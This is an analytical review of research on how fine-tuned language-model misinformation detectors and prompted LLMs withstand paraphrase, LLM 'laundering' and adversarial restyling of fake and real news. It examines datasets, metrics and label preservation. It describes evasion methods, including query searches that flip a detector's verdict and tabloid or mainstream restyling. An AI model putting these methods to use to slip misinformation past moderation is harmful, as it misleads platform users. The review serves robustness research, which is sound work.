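# How well fine-tuned language models withstand adversarial rewording: evidence from misinformation detection

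## What a misinformation detector is and how rewording tests it

A misinformation detector is a program that labels a text, such as a news article or a social media post, usually as "real" or "fake". *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Major platforms run such programs on users' posts, either to filter them before a human moderator reviews them or to make the whole decision (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*). Researchers usually test a detector on articles held back from its training dataset, and on some datasets it scores above 90 per cent. But someone whose post has been blocked can reword the same claim and try again, and the score on held-back articles is a poor predictor of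 whether the detector will catch the new version.

### What the detector has to go on

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) defines the task in its simplest form as predicting whether news texts are real or fake, given a collection in which some are already labelled. The only input is the text, without its author, web address, a record of who shared it or any reference work for checking its claims.

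Przybyła and colleagues list three bases for assessing credibility, which are the writing style, the truth of the claims, and how the text spreads through social and traditional media. A text-only detector has full access to the style and none to how the text spread, and it can check the claims only as far as the model's weights store the relevant facts. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements. In one of them, a candidate announcing a run for president said that US gross domestic product had just come in below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, gave the claim its lowest grade because growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, a count that nobody could get from the wording of the statement.

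Some systems do receive evidence. BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark for testing attacks on such classifiers, includes a fact-checking task in which the model receives a claim with sentences from Wikipedia and decides whether they support or refute it. Comparing two texts is a better-defined problem than judging an article alone, but someone first has to find the right sentences.

Detecting machine-written text is a different task from detecting falsehood, since both people and language models can write true or false reports. If an LLM paraphrases an article written by a person, its label changes from human-written to machine-written, but its true or false label should stay the same.

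### How an encoder and a prompted LLM reach a verdict

A fine-tuned encoder begins as a pretrained text model such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The program cuts the article into tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops whatever lies beyond a fixed limit, 512 tokens in the RoBERTa-based detector of Wu and colleagues. The encoder turns the tokens into one list of numbers that stands for the whole article. A classification layer, a small network on top of the encoder, maps that list to two scores, z_real and z_fake, and a standard formula converts the scores into a probability:

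P(fake) = exp(z_fake) / (exp(z_real) + exp(z_fake))

The verdict is "fake" when P(fake) exceeds one half.

Training compares these probabilities with the labels. The loss for each labelled article is −log P(correct label), which is large when the detector is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the layer together to reduce this loss. It uses only the text and the label, so relying on any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether or not that feature has a bearing on truth. A detector can therefore come to depend on a shortcut such as a publisher's house style.

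A zero-shot LLM gets none of this training. The researcher puts the article in a prompt and asks whether it is real or fake. Wu and colleagues require the model to answer "Real" or "Fake" and then explain, but they score only the first word. They also make the model choose its most likely token at every step, to keep the answer stable. Their models, two versions of GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the set-up is still the usual one. A model that has never trained on a dataset's labels cannot have learned its publishers' habits from them, though it may still associate certain ways of writing with false news.

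Wei and colleagues also survey newer systems that give an LLM retrieved documents or let it browse the web. These are not text-only detectors, so a score for one kind should not be used to judge the other.

### The datasets, and who assigned the labels

Six datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Texts | Fake | Real | Basis of "fake" | Basis of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Political news articles | 432 | 624 | Fact-checkers' verdict | Fact-checkers' verdict |
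| GossipCop | Celebrity news articles | 5,323 | 16,817 | Fact-checkers' rating below 5 out of 10 | Publication by E! Online |
| LUN | News articles | 60,481 | 13,995 | Type of website | Trusted news agencies and papers |
| LIAR | Short political statements | 12,836 in all, on a six-step scale | | Fact-checkers' verdict | Fact-checkers' verdict |
| COVID-19 set | Posts and short articles | 5,100 | 5,600 | Fact-checking sites, manual verification | Official or verified account, plus a reading for usefulness |
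| WELFake | News articles | 37,106 | 35,028 | Four older datasets | Four older datasets |

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) combines political stories from PolitiFact with celebrity stories from GossipCop. Journalists and domain experts judged each political story. GossipCop was a site for debunking rumours, and nearly 90 per cent of its stories scored below 5, so it supplied many fake articles but very few real ones. Shu and colleagues therefore collected articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site, and counted them all as real, so "real" in the GossipCop data means that E! Online published the article.

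LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) goes further in this direction, labeling articles by their source without anyone checking their claims. An article from The Onion, for example, is unreliable because The Onion published it. In *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) took trusted articles from a newswire corpus and the rest from seven websites, which they sorted into satire, hoax and propaganda using a magazine's list. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) warns that a model trained on labels of this kind may learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news. Rashkin and colleagues saw something similar when their four-way classifier's F1 fell from 0.91 on sites it had trained on to 0.65 on sites it had not.

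The COVID-19 set mixes the two ways of labelling. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, took the fake posts from fact-checking sites and social media and verified them by hand. The real posts are tweets from 14 sources such as the World Health Organization. A person read each tweet and kept it if it contained useful information on the pandemic, which tests relevance more than truth. A simple classifier using word frequencies reached an F1 of 93.32 per cent on this set.

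WELFake, with 72,134 articles, is nearly as large as LUN. Verma, Agrawal and colleagues, in *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, merged four older collections and do not say who assigned the labels. One of the four is called Reuters. Rajput (2024), in *Fake News Dataset*, describes a collection whose true articles all come from Reuters.com and whose fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. If that is the same material, WELFake has publisher labels too. The WELFake creators' classifier reached 96.73 per cent, according to the University of Klagenfurt's *Paper accepted in IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems Journal*.

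Accuracy is much lower on LIAR, where PolitiFact's editors judged every statement. The statements average 17.9 tokens. Always guessing the most common of the six grades is right 20.8 per cent of the time, and Wang's best text-only model was right 27.0 per cent of the time. The comparison with 93 or 97 per cent is loose, because six grades are harder to predict than two and the models date from 2017. Other researchers merge the six grades into two. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019), for example, counts "half-true" and above as true.

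Experiments often use only part of a dataset. Wu and colleagues used 450 articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 from GossipCop and 7,500 from LUN, with equal numbers of real and fake articles. They kept the newest fifth of the PolitiFact articles for testing. That is only 90 articles, so each one changes the score by 1.1 percentage points, and a score of 88 per cent has a standard error of more than 3 points. They describe the split between LUN training and test articles once as random and once as having no publisher in common. The difference matters, and the two descriptions can hardly both be true when the articles come from so few sites.

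### Scores, and how to read a drop

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test articles that the detector classifies correctly. These articles come from the same dataset as the training articles. Adversarial accuracy is the percentage the detector classifies correctly after someone has reworded the test articles to mislead it. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy, in percentage points.

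Many papers report macro-F1 alongside or instead of accuracy. For a single class, such as fake, precision P is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, recall R is the share of fake articles that the detector catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for fake and the F1 for real. It helps avoid rewarding a detector that favours one answer. On the full GossipCop collection, a detector that labelled every article real would have an accuracy of 76 per cent but a macro-F1 of 43 per cent, because its F1 for fake articles would be zero.

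Macro-F1 is useful alongside accuracy even when the classes are equal in size. On balanced GossipCop articles, one of the GPT-3.5 models that Wu and colleagues prompted scored 58.3 per cent in accuracy and 50.4 in macro-F1. Together, these figures imply that the model correctly classified about 98 per cent of one class and about 18 per cent of the other.

Drops are harder to compare than scores. Take two invented detectors on a balanced test set:

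| | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 22% |
| Detector B | 60 | 55 | 5 points | 8% |

B holds up better by both measures of the drop, absolute and relative. But A's final score is 15 points higher, so anyone choosing a detector for reworded articles would pick A. The two could also be called tied, because each lost half its lead over random guessing, which is right half the time. A's lead fell from 40 points to 20, and B's from 10 to 5. The absolute and relative drops can also rank detectors differently. For example, a fall from 90 to 80 is larger in points than one from 60 to 51, but smaller as a percentage of the starting score.

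Papers do not always specify whether a fall in score is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that F1 decreases by up to 38 per cent, but the score fell from 70.97 to 32.64, which is 38 points, or 54 per cent of the starting score.

### Three strengths of test

The mildest test is a fixed paraphrase. The tester rewords every test article once, with no target style, for instance by translating it into another language and back, and then runs the detector on the results. The detector has no influence on the wording. The drop in the detector's performance is roughly what careless or innocent rewording would cause.

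Fixed restyling changes the style of articles in a direction chosen to mislead detectors. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles in the style of a tabloid and the fake ones in the style of a mainstream outlet, so that the style is misleading in both classes. They paired each of two tabloids with each of two mainstream outlets, which gave four test sets. The tester guesses what detectors depend on without querying any of them. Every detector gets the same texts, so the scores are directly comparable.

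In a search against the detector, an attacking program submits variants of the text one at a time, checking the detector's response to each, until the verdict flips or the attempts run out. Przybyła and colleagues describe a case in which a small neural network classified a sentence about the "hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95 per cent confidence. On the 26th attempt, the program changed the opening word from "Despite" to "Given", and the network classified the sentence as not propaganda, with 55 per cent confidence.

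How much damage a search for rewordings can do depends on what the attacker can see and how many queries the attacker can make. In BODEGA, the attacker sees the detector's verdict and probability, a general description of its architecture, and the training data, but not the weights. Queries are counted but not limited. A platform would probably reveal less and cut off a user who tried hundreds of versions, so results from an unlimited search are closer to a worst case, but only for the kind of change the search tries. Many searches swap single words or characters, while restyling rewrites the whole article, so a detector could in principle withstand the search and still fail on restyled text.

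### Whether the true label survives

All of these tests assume label preservation, which means that the reworded text has the same true label as the original. If a paraphrasing program drops the false claim from a fake article, the remaining text may be true. In that case, a detector that answers "real" is correct, but the tester records an error. Label preservation can also fail for real articles, if a tabloid-style rewrite adds an exaggeration.

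Keeping a sentence's whole meaning would be enough to keep its label, but the condition requires only that the label stay the same. Replacing "Despite" with "Given", for example, turns a concession into a reason, but the sentence still contains the loaded word "hysteria" and presumably still counts as propaganda.

Similarity scores cannot guarantee that a reworded text still deserves its original label, since adding "not" changes only a few characters but reverses a claim. Researchers commonly set a minimum similarity and count every flipped verdict above it. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows where to set that threshold, especially for credibility, where a few swapped words might make a sound article unreliable. They instead score each rewrite that flips the verdict by multiplying its similarity in meaning by its similarity in spelling. This better measures how much the text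 changed, but it still assumes that the label remains correct. Wu and colleagues test meaning more directly in the reworded articles they use for training. They use GPT-3.5 to extract the central claim from each version and check whether the original and the rewrite entail each other, but the check is not independent because GPT-3.5 also wrote the rewrites.

The condition is harder even to state when labels are based on the publisher. An E! Online article is labelled real because of where it appeared, but GPT-3.5's tabloid version of it never appeared there. The label carries over to that version only if it was a judgement on the article's claims, which nobody who built the dataset had checked.

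## Plain paraphrase, and whether the meaning survives it

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) is the broadest test of rewording with no target style. Das and Dodge had three language models paraphrase both real and fake texts, then compared 17 detectors' scores on the originals and on each set of paraphrases. On the COVID-19 set, every detector lost accuracy, usually between 1 and 6 points. Nobody checked by hand that the paraphrases still made the same claims, so some of that loss may come from changes in meaning.

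### Seventeen detectors and three paraphrasers

Three of the detectors are fine-tuned pretrained models (BERT, T5 and Llama). Two more, a CNN and an LSTM, are older kinds of neural network. The other 12 pair four classical algorithms (logistic regression, support vector machine or SVM, random forest and decision tree) with three ways of turning a text into numbers. One of these is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. The paraphrasers were GPT, Llama and an older transformer model called Pegasus. Das and Dodge do not say which versions of GPT and Llama they used. They also do not state outright that they trained the detectors only on human-written text, though the comparison makes little sense otherwise.

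The table gives accuracy on the COVID-19 set, in per cent, for seven of the detectors and the average for all 17.

| Detector | Original | GPT paraphrase | Llama paraphrase | Pegasus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| T5 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama | 93.9 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 87.9 |
| LSTM | 92.4 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 |
| SVM, TF-IDF | 92.1 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
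| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 91.3 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Decision tree, TF-IDF | 84.6 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |

BERT lost 0.8 points on GPT's paraphrases, 2.8 on Llama's and 5.3 on Pegasus's. The loss on GPT's paraphrases is very small, about 17 posts if the test set was a fifth of the 10,554 posts. The largest drop for any detector was 6.8 points, for the CNN on Pegasus's paraphrases.

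The SVM with TF-IDF lost 1.3, 2.5 and 5.7 points, almost the same as BERT. This is a little surprising, because the SVM treats synonyms as unrelated words, whereas BERT learned a good deal about synonyms in pretraining and should cope better when they are swapped. Das and Dodge conclude that the pretrained models are the most robust. Those models do have the highest scores after paraphrase, but they also had the highest scores before it, and their scores did not fall by less.

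The choice of paraphraser mattered more than the choice of detector. For all 17 detectors, performance fell more with Pegasus than with GPT. Pegasus may change the wording more, or it may lose part of the content, in which case no detector could have recovered it.

The published scores also average over real and fake posts, so we cannot tell whether the extra errors were fake posts that passed as real, which is what an evader wants, or real posts that the detectors flagged as fake.

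### Why LIAR says little about robustness

On LIAR, with all six grades kept, the detectors scored between 18.0 and 27.4 per cent on the original statements. BERT scored 25.1 per cent on the originals, 26.6 on the GPT paraphrases and 25.6 on each of the other two sets of paraphrases. Of the 17 detectors, 11 scored higher on the GPT paraphrases than on the originals.

This is not evidence that the models are robust, because BERT beats always guessing the most common grade by only about 4 points. That is roughly all it could lose if paraphrase destroyed everything it had learned. A test on a tenth of LIAR's statements would have a standard error of 1.2 points, so a real loss of a point or two would be hard to see.

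### How an altered claim distorts the result

Suppose a detector is right about a text's actual label with probability a, before and after paraphrase, so that it is perfectly robust. Suppose also that a share q of the paraphrases have changed so much that their true label has flipped. The tester still marks against the old labels, so the measured accuracy is

(1 − q)a + q(1 − a) = a − q(2a − 1)

If paraphrasing changes the correct label of a fraction q of the texts, a detector with accuracy a appears to lose q(2a − 1) even if it works as well as before. BERT's accuracy is 0.93, so its apparent loss is 0.86q. Changed labels in 6.2 per cent of the Pegasus paraphrases, or about one in 16, would account for BERT's entire 5.3-point fall on them. The figure is one in 31 for Llama's paraphrases and about one in 108 for GPT's.

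The calculation assumes that the detector's answer changes whenever the claim does. But a text-only detector that relies mainly on style will often repeat its old answer, which the tester would mark correct. The figures are therefore not estimates of how many claims changed, and it would probably take more altered posts to account for the whole fall. Still, they are small enough that the quality of the paraphrases needs checking.

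### What BERTScore can detect

Das and Dodge checked their paraphrases with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. A pretrained model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. For each token in the paraphrase, the program finds the most similar token in the original and records the similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists). Precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is the average when each token in the original is matched to the most similar token in the paraphrase. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in F1.

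BERTScore compares tokens by their meaning in context, so it gives credit for a good synonym, unlike older measures based on matching words. But it averages over tokens, so a paraphrase can reverse a claim and still score highly. If a paraphraser changes only "rose" to "fell" in a 20-token sentence, and those two words have a similarity of 0.6 while the others match almost perfectly, the score is about 0.98.

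Measured by BERTScore, GPT's paraphrases stayed closest to the originals and Pegasus's strayed furthest. On the COVID-19 set, the gap between GPT and Pegasus was 1.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 between GPT and Llama. The detectors' average losses followed the same order, at 2.0 points for GPT, 3.0 for Llama and 5.2 for Pegasus. A lower BERTScore is consistent with both explanations of these losses, because the score falls when either the wording or the content moves away from the original.

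### Sentiment shift

Das and Dodge used LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict, to see why particular posts fooled a detector. BERT correctly labelled one post as fake, and LIME gave high weight to words such as "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama's paraphrase of that post contained more positive phrases, such as "essential tip", and BERT labelled it as true. A sentiment analyser rated the original 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the paraphrase 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive.

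They then measured the change across the dataset. Write P and N for the positive and negative scores of a text, with h for the human version and l for the language model's:

S = (P_h − N_h) − (P_l − N_l)

Each bracket lies between −1 and 1, so if S is above 1 or below −1, the sentiment must have changed sign. That happened in 0.45 per cent of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 posts. S was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 6.86 per cent, and many of these had a high BERTScore. Das and Dodge consider such texts more likely than not to have changed sign, but they would also include a text that went from 0.9 to 0.3, which is still positive.

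Tone plausibly affects the verdict. In an example from *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), an LLM made a fake article sound positive and the detector then misclassified it. But that change was deliberate, and 6.86 per cent is a small share. The evidence also lacks a comparison of error rates between posts whose sentiment shifted and posts whose sentiment did not. Das and Dodge acknowledge that nobody has validated their measure and that the explanation needs a fuller study. Their later conference version, *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, again calls sentiment shift a possible explanation.

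A paraphrase can also change a statement's sentiment without changing its claim. A false claim about a cure is still false if it sounds more cheerful after paraphrase, and a detector that now accepts it has made a mistake. A second example from Das and Dodge is harder to classify. GPT's version of a LIAR statement contained the words "not known to", which they think made it ambiguous. Saying that something is not known to happen is weaker than saying that it does not happen, and a fact-checker might well grade the two differently.

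### How other researchers checked their rewrites

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used human judges to test whether rewrites kept the original meaning. Three experts each saw 100 pairs of an original and its rewrite, mixed with 100 pairs of texts matched at random, and judged whether the two texts in each pair described the same fact. Their accuracies were 94.0, 87.0 and 92.5 per cent, an average of 91.2. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among judges beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.838.

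The 91.2 per cent is the share of all pairs that the experts judged correctly, not the share of rewrites that kept their facts. Half of the pairs were random mismatches. If the experts got all of those right, they accepted only about 82 per cent of the real pairs. If all their mistakes were on the random pairs, they accepted every real one. The actual share is somewhere between, and I would not expect it to be near 100 per cent, because random mismatches are usually easy to spot.

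The sample also covered every kind of rewrite in the study, including requests to turn a sentence into a news story, which added many invented details. Plain paraphrase was the most faithful kind in the examples that Wan and colleagues examined, so its own figure is probably higher. They also trained and tested detectors on the rewritten texts and found only small changes in accuracy. This shows that the rewrites still contain something that predicts the label, but it could be the topic as easily as the truth of the claim. (The much larger losses in their main experiment come from detectors trained on data with a planted shortcut.)

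Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each version of an article entailed the other's central claim. It answered yes for 86.2 per cent of GossipCop pairs in one direction and 89.2 per cent in the other, and for 89.2 and 87.5 per cent of LUN pairs. At least one pair in eight therefore failed in one direction or the other. Some of these failures may be GPT-3.5's mistakes, since nobody measured how often it rejects a claim taken from the article it is checking. The check covered only rewrites in an objective tone, not the restyled articles that Wu and colleagues used to test the detectors.

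Passing the check does not guarantee the same label either. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a fake story refers to photos of a celebrity's daughter smoking marijuana, and in the objective version she is "allegedly" smoking it. The subject and the central claim are the same, but the wording of the second version is less definite.

Checks like these can detect a rewrite that is about something else or has dropped the main claim. They are much less reliable at detecting a softened verb, an added "allegedly" or a changed number. A stronger test would have fact-checkers label the rewrites without seeing the originals, but none of these studies did that.

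### A newer test on whole articles

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, tested newer paraphrasers on ISOT, a collection of political news from 2016 and 2017. The detectors were trained on human-written articles and not updated afterwards. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrote 1,000 fake articles once, under instructions to keep the claim but use a different, unspecified style. The real articles were not rewritten.

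Mehdiyev used a vote of three LLM judges to check whether each rewrite kept the original claim, and at least 99 per cent did. The detectors were tested on the 906 articles whose rewrites by all three paraphrasers passed this check. The scores are F1 on the fake class, times 100.

| Detector | Original | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
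| DeBERTa-v3-large | 98.5 | 89.4 | 73.8 | 86.3 |
| SVM, TF-IDF | 99.6 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 97.7 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 85.6 |

DeBERTa scored 73.8 on Claude's rewrites, which means it missed about four in ten of them. When the scores are converted to accuracy over both classes, to match the COVID-19 results, RoBERTa's losses are about 5 to 11 points and DeBERTa's about 8 to 20.

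Two of the three judges were also paraphrasers in the experiment, so the 99 per cent figure deserves some caution. But altered claims can hardly be the main cause of DeBERTa's worst result, because on the same 906 rewrites by Claude, RoBERTa's F1 fell by 5.8 points and DeBERTa's by 24.7. The difference must come from the detectors, though each was trained only once, so it could partly be luck. Mehdiyev concludes that larger detectors are more fragile, but by the paper's own figures DeBERTa-v3-large is the smaller of the two, with 304 million parameters to RoBERTa-large's 355 million.

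Although no target style was named, the rewrites all changed in similar ways. Sentences became 26 to 32 per cent shorter, exclamation marks fell by about half, and words such as "definitely" became much rarer. ISOT's fake articles come from hyperpartisan publishers, so these changes removed some of the features that set them apart from ordinary news. Asking for a different style makes this a harsher test than a simple paraphrase, and probably explains part of the larger loss.

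*MPCG* (2025) reports a still larger drop for encoders, of up to 35.6 macro-F1 points. However, its LLMs rewrote claims to suit assigned personas, and the claims drifted further from their original meaning with each round, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of plain paraphrase.

The best estimate is that plain paraphrase, in the strict sense, lowers BERT's score by about 1 to 5 points and the scores of the other fine-tuned pretrained models by up to about 6. This estimate comes from one dataset of short posts, and some of the loss may be due to paraphrases that changed the claim. When an LLM rewrites whole articles in an unspecified new style, models typically lose 5 to 11 points, though DeBERTa lost 20 on Claude's rewrites.

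## Fine-tuned detectors on articles rewritten in another style

Fine-tuned detectors typically lose 5 to 11 points when articles are rewritten in an unspecified new style, but they can lose far more when the style is chosen to mislead. The loss depends mostly on the dataset. In the best-known test, by Wu and colleagues, RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell by 3 points on GossipCop, 11 on PolitiFact and 30 on LUN.

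### Four test sets with the styles reversed

In this test, GPT-3.5 rewrote the real articles in the style of a tabloid (the National Enquirer or The Sun) and the fake ones in the style of a mainstream outlet (CNN or The New York Times). The four test sets, A to D, are often called the SheepDog sets, after the detector that Wu and colleagues built to withstand them. One fake article in LUN promotes cannabis oil as a treatment for cancer. A RoBERTa detector classified the original as fake but two restyled versions as real.

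This test changes the style of both real and fake articles, in opposite directions, which makes it harsher than changing only the fake ones. A detector that judged by style alone might classify about 82 per cent of the original articles correctly. Its accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent if only the fake articles took on a mainstream style, or if every article took on the same style, because style would no longer separate the classes. If real and fake articles swapped styles completely, its accuracy would fall to 18 per cent. A detector can therefore score below chance in this test, and a score near 50 per cent does not mean that it is guessing.

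Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, used the same four outlets but appear to have restyled the whole test set after one outlet at a time. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. An ordinary trained detector averaged 0.855 on restyled PolitiFact articles and 0.845 on GossipCop. The detector could still be calling many real articles fake, because AUC doesn't change if tabloid style raises every article's score by the same amount. These AUC figures can't be compared with the F1 scores of Wu and colleagues.

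### Scores on the restyled articles

The table gives macro-F1 on the original test articles and on set A. SAFE is a convolutional network, and Wu and colleagues used a text-only version of it. SentGCN is a graph network that treats an article as a set of linked sentences. Unlike the three encoders, neither SAFE nor SentGCN is a pretrained language model.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
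|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.99 → 72.31 | 74.50 → 68.98 | 80.96 → 56.35 |
| RoBERTa | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| DeBERTa | 86.30 → 74.57 | 73.80 → 70.95 | 83.67 → 53.33 |
| SAFE | 79.85 → 71.11 | 70.64 → 67.71 | 79.46 → 66.34 |
| SentGCN | 80.77 → 66.95 | 69.29 → 63.70 | 79.66 → 63.01 |

These are averages over ten training runs. That reduces the luck of training but not the luck of which articles are in the test set, and RoBERTa's 11-point loss on PolitiFact comes to about ten articles out of 90. LUN has 1,500 test articles, so its much larger losses are not in doubt. (Wu and colleagues give BERT's score on LUN set A as 56.35 in one place and 53.97 in another, which makes no difference to the argument.)

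On LUN's rewritten articles, SAFE scored 14 points higher than RoBERTa and SentGCN 11 points higher, although both had scored slightly lower than RoBERTa on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may be more prone to overfitting to style. That could be true of LUN, but SentGCN, which is not pretrained, lost more than RoBERTa on PolitiFact and GossipCop and had the lowest set A score of any trained detector there.

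Giving a detector more information about tone didn't help either. DualEmo, which adds emotion features to BERT, had one of the best clean scores on PolitiFact (87.76) but lost 15.34 points on set A, more than any other trained detector on that dataset.

Set A is close to the worst case. RoBERTa's scores on all four sets show how much depends on the choice of outlet:

| Set | Real articles in the style of | Fake articles in the style of | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
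|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | National Enquirer | CNN | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| B | National Enquirer | The New York Times | 74.95 | 70.47 | 53.62 |
| C | The Sun | CNN | 78.28 | 72.56 | 68.31 |
| D | The Sun | The New York Times | 77.05 | 72.02 | 69.46 |

Replacing CNN with The New York Times changes the score by at most about one point. Replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun raises it by about 2 points on PolitiFact and GossipCop and by 16 on LUN. On average across the four sets, RoBERTa loses 21 points on LUN rather than 30.

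Sets A and C presumably contain the same CNN-style fake articles, so the 16-point gap between them on LUN must come from the real ones. Real articles are half of the test set, and macro-F1 roughly tracks accuracy when the classes are balanced, so the gap among real articles is around 32 points, or about 240 of the 750. RoBERTa classified these articles as real in the style of The Sun and as fake in the style of the National Enquirer. The drop in score on LUN therefore includes many false alarms as well as any fake articles RoBERTa missed. Wu and colleagues do not publish separate scores for the two classes, so the exact split is unknown.

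Labelling a restyled real article as fake is a mistake only if the article is still true, and Wu and colleagues did not check the claims in the restyled test articles. GPT-3.5 may well exaggerate or add an insinuation when it imitates the National Enquirer, perhaps more than when it imitates The Sun. RoBERTa could therefore have been right to reject some of the restyled real articles.

### The "38 per cent" figure

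Many later papers summarise this experiment with one number. For instance, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports a decline of up to 38 per cent in the F1 of state-of-the-art detectors. This is the 38-point fall from the abstract by Wu and colleagues. They measured it on Llama 2, which they prompted but did not train, so it does not show how far a fine-tuned detector's F1 falls.

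KPT had the largest fall of any fine-tuned model, dropping 31.83 F1 points on LUN, from 84.06 to 52.23. It is a pretrained encoder that learns the task by filling in a blank, with many related words standing for each label. The drop is 37.9 per cent of KPT's starting score, so it is correct that trained detectors lose up to 38 per cent of their F1 in relative terms. The match with the abstract's figure is a coincidence, because that figure has a different basis.

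Some summaries also misstate the direction of the rewriting. The introduction to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) attributes the "roughly 38%" to rewriting fake articles in a neutral, authoritative register, although the methods section correctly says that the real articles change too. A drop on sets A to D doesn't show how well disguise alone works, because these sets mix disguised fake articles with real articles made to look disreputable, and an evader produces only the disguised fakes.

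### Why LUN suffers most

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the large losses on LUN. Its training and test articles come from different publishers, and its fake class is a mixture of satire, hoax and propaganda, each with its own way of writing. Vaibhav, Annasamy and Hovy (2019), in *Do Sentence Interactions Matter?*, list the publishers in the dataset's original division:

| Type | Publishers in training | Publishers in testing |
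|---|---|---|
| Trusted | A newswire corpus, without two of its sources | The two remaining newswire sources |
| Satire | The Onion | The Borowitz Report, Clickhole |
| Hoax | American News | DC Gazette |
| Propaganda | Activist Report | The Natural News |

They also measured how much detectors' performance drops on articles from new publishers when the articles haven't been rewritten. Their detectors sorted articles into the four types. A BERT-based detector reached an F1 of 95.07 on held-out articles from the training publishers, but 54.87 on articles from the new publishers. A convolutional network fell from 96.48 to 54.04 and a graph network from 96.76 to 65.0. These are 2019 models, but the drops show that much of a score in the nineties can come from recognising particular websites.

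Wu and colleagues describe their split of LUN both as random and as by publisher, and these figures also help to settle which it was. On a random split, every test publisher would also appear in training, and telling real from fake is easier than choosing among four types, so RoBERTa should have scored 95 per cent or more. It classified about 82.5 per cent of the unaltered articles correctly, which fits a split by publisher much better.

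Using separate publishers for training and testing cannot fully explain the drop, though. If RoBERTa's clean score comes from publishers it had never seen, that score already includes the effect of unfamiliar publishers, and restyling lowered it by another 30 points. The separation does explain which features RoBERTa could still use on the clean articles. A habit peculiar to The Onion does not help in recognising Clickhole, so the features that still worked on the new sites had to be common to newswire copy or to unreliable sites in general. The broad contrast between sober and sensational prose, which GPT-3.5 reversed, is a good candidate.

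The mixture of types probably pushes a detector in the same direction. Satirical stories and propaganda have little in common in what they claim or how they look. *Fact Checking*, a University of Washington page that accompanies the dataset, gives average article lengths of 204 tokens for American News, 350 for The Onion and 1,169 for Activist Report. The trusted articles all come from newswire services, so a detector can easily reduce its training loss by learning what newswire copy looks like and calling everything else fake. Such a detector would reject a genuine wire report that no longer read like one, which seems to have happened with the National Enquirer versions.

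Training also did little to make the detectors do anything else, because Rashkin and colleagues labelled the articles by source. Still, this account is an interpretation of the scores. Wu and colleagues offer their two reasons as a possible explanation and did not test them separately. They could have done so by restyling articles from publishers in the detector's training data, or by training on one type of fake article at a time.

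### What the small loss on GossipCop means

RoBERTa lost only 3 points on GossipCop, but its clean score was only 74. The table shows how much of its lead over random guessing disappeared on each dataset:

| Dataset | Lead before | Lead on set A | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 37.4 | 26.2 | 30% |
| GossipCop | 24.1 | 21.0 | 13% |
| LUN | 32.1 | 2.5 | 92% |

GossipCop still has the best result. RoBERTa could have lost 24 points there and lost only 3, so a low starting score can't explain the small loss by itself. Most of what RoBERTa had learned from celebrity news still worked after the change of style. This doesn't show that RoBERTa was checking whether the stories were true, because it may have relied on names and subjects, which stay the same when the style changes. E! Online may cover different celebrities and events from the sites whose rumours GossipCop debunked. It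 is also an entertainment site, so a tabloid version of its articles may be less of a change than a tabloid version of a wire report.

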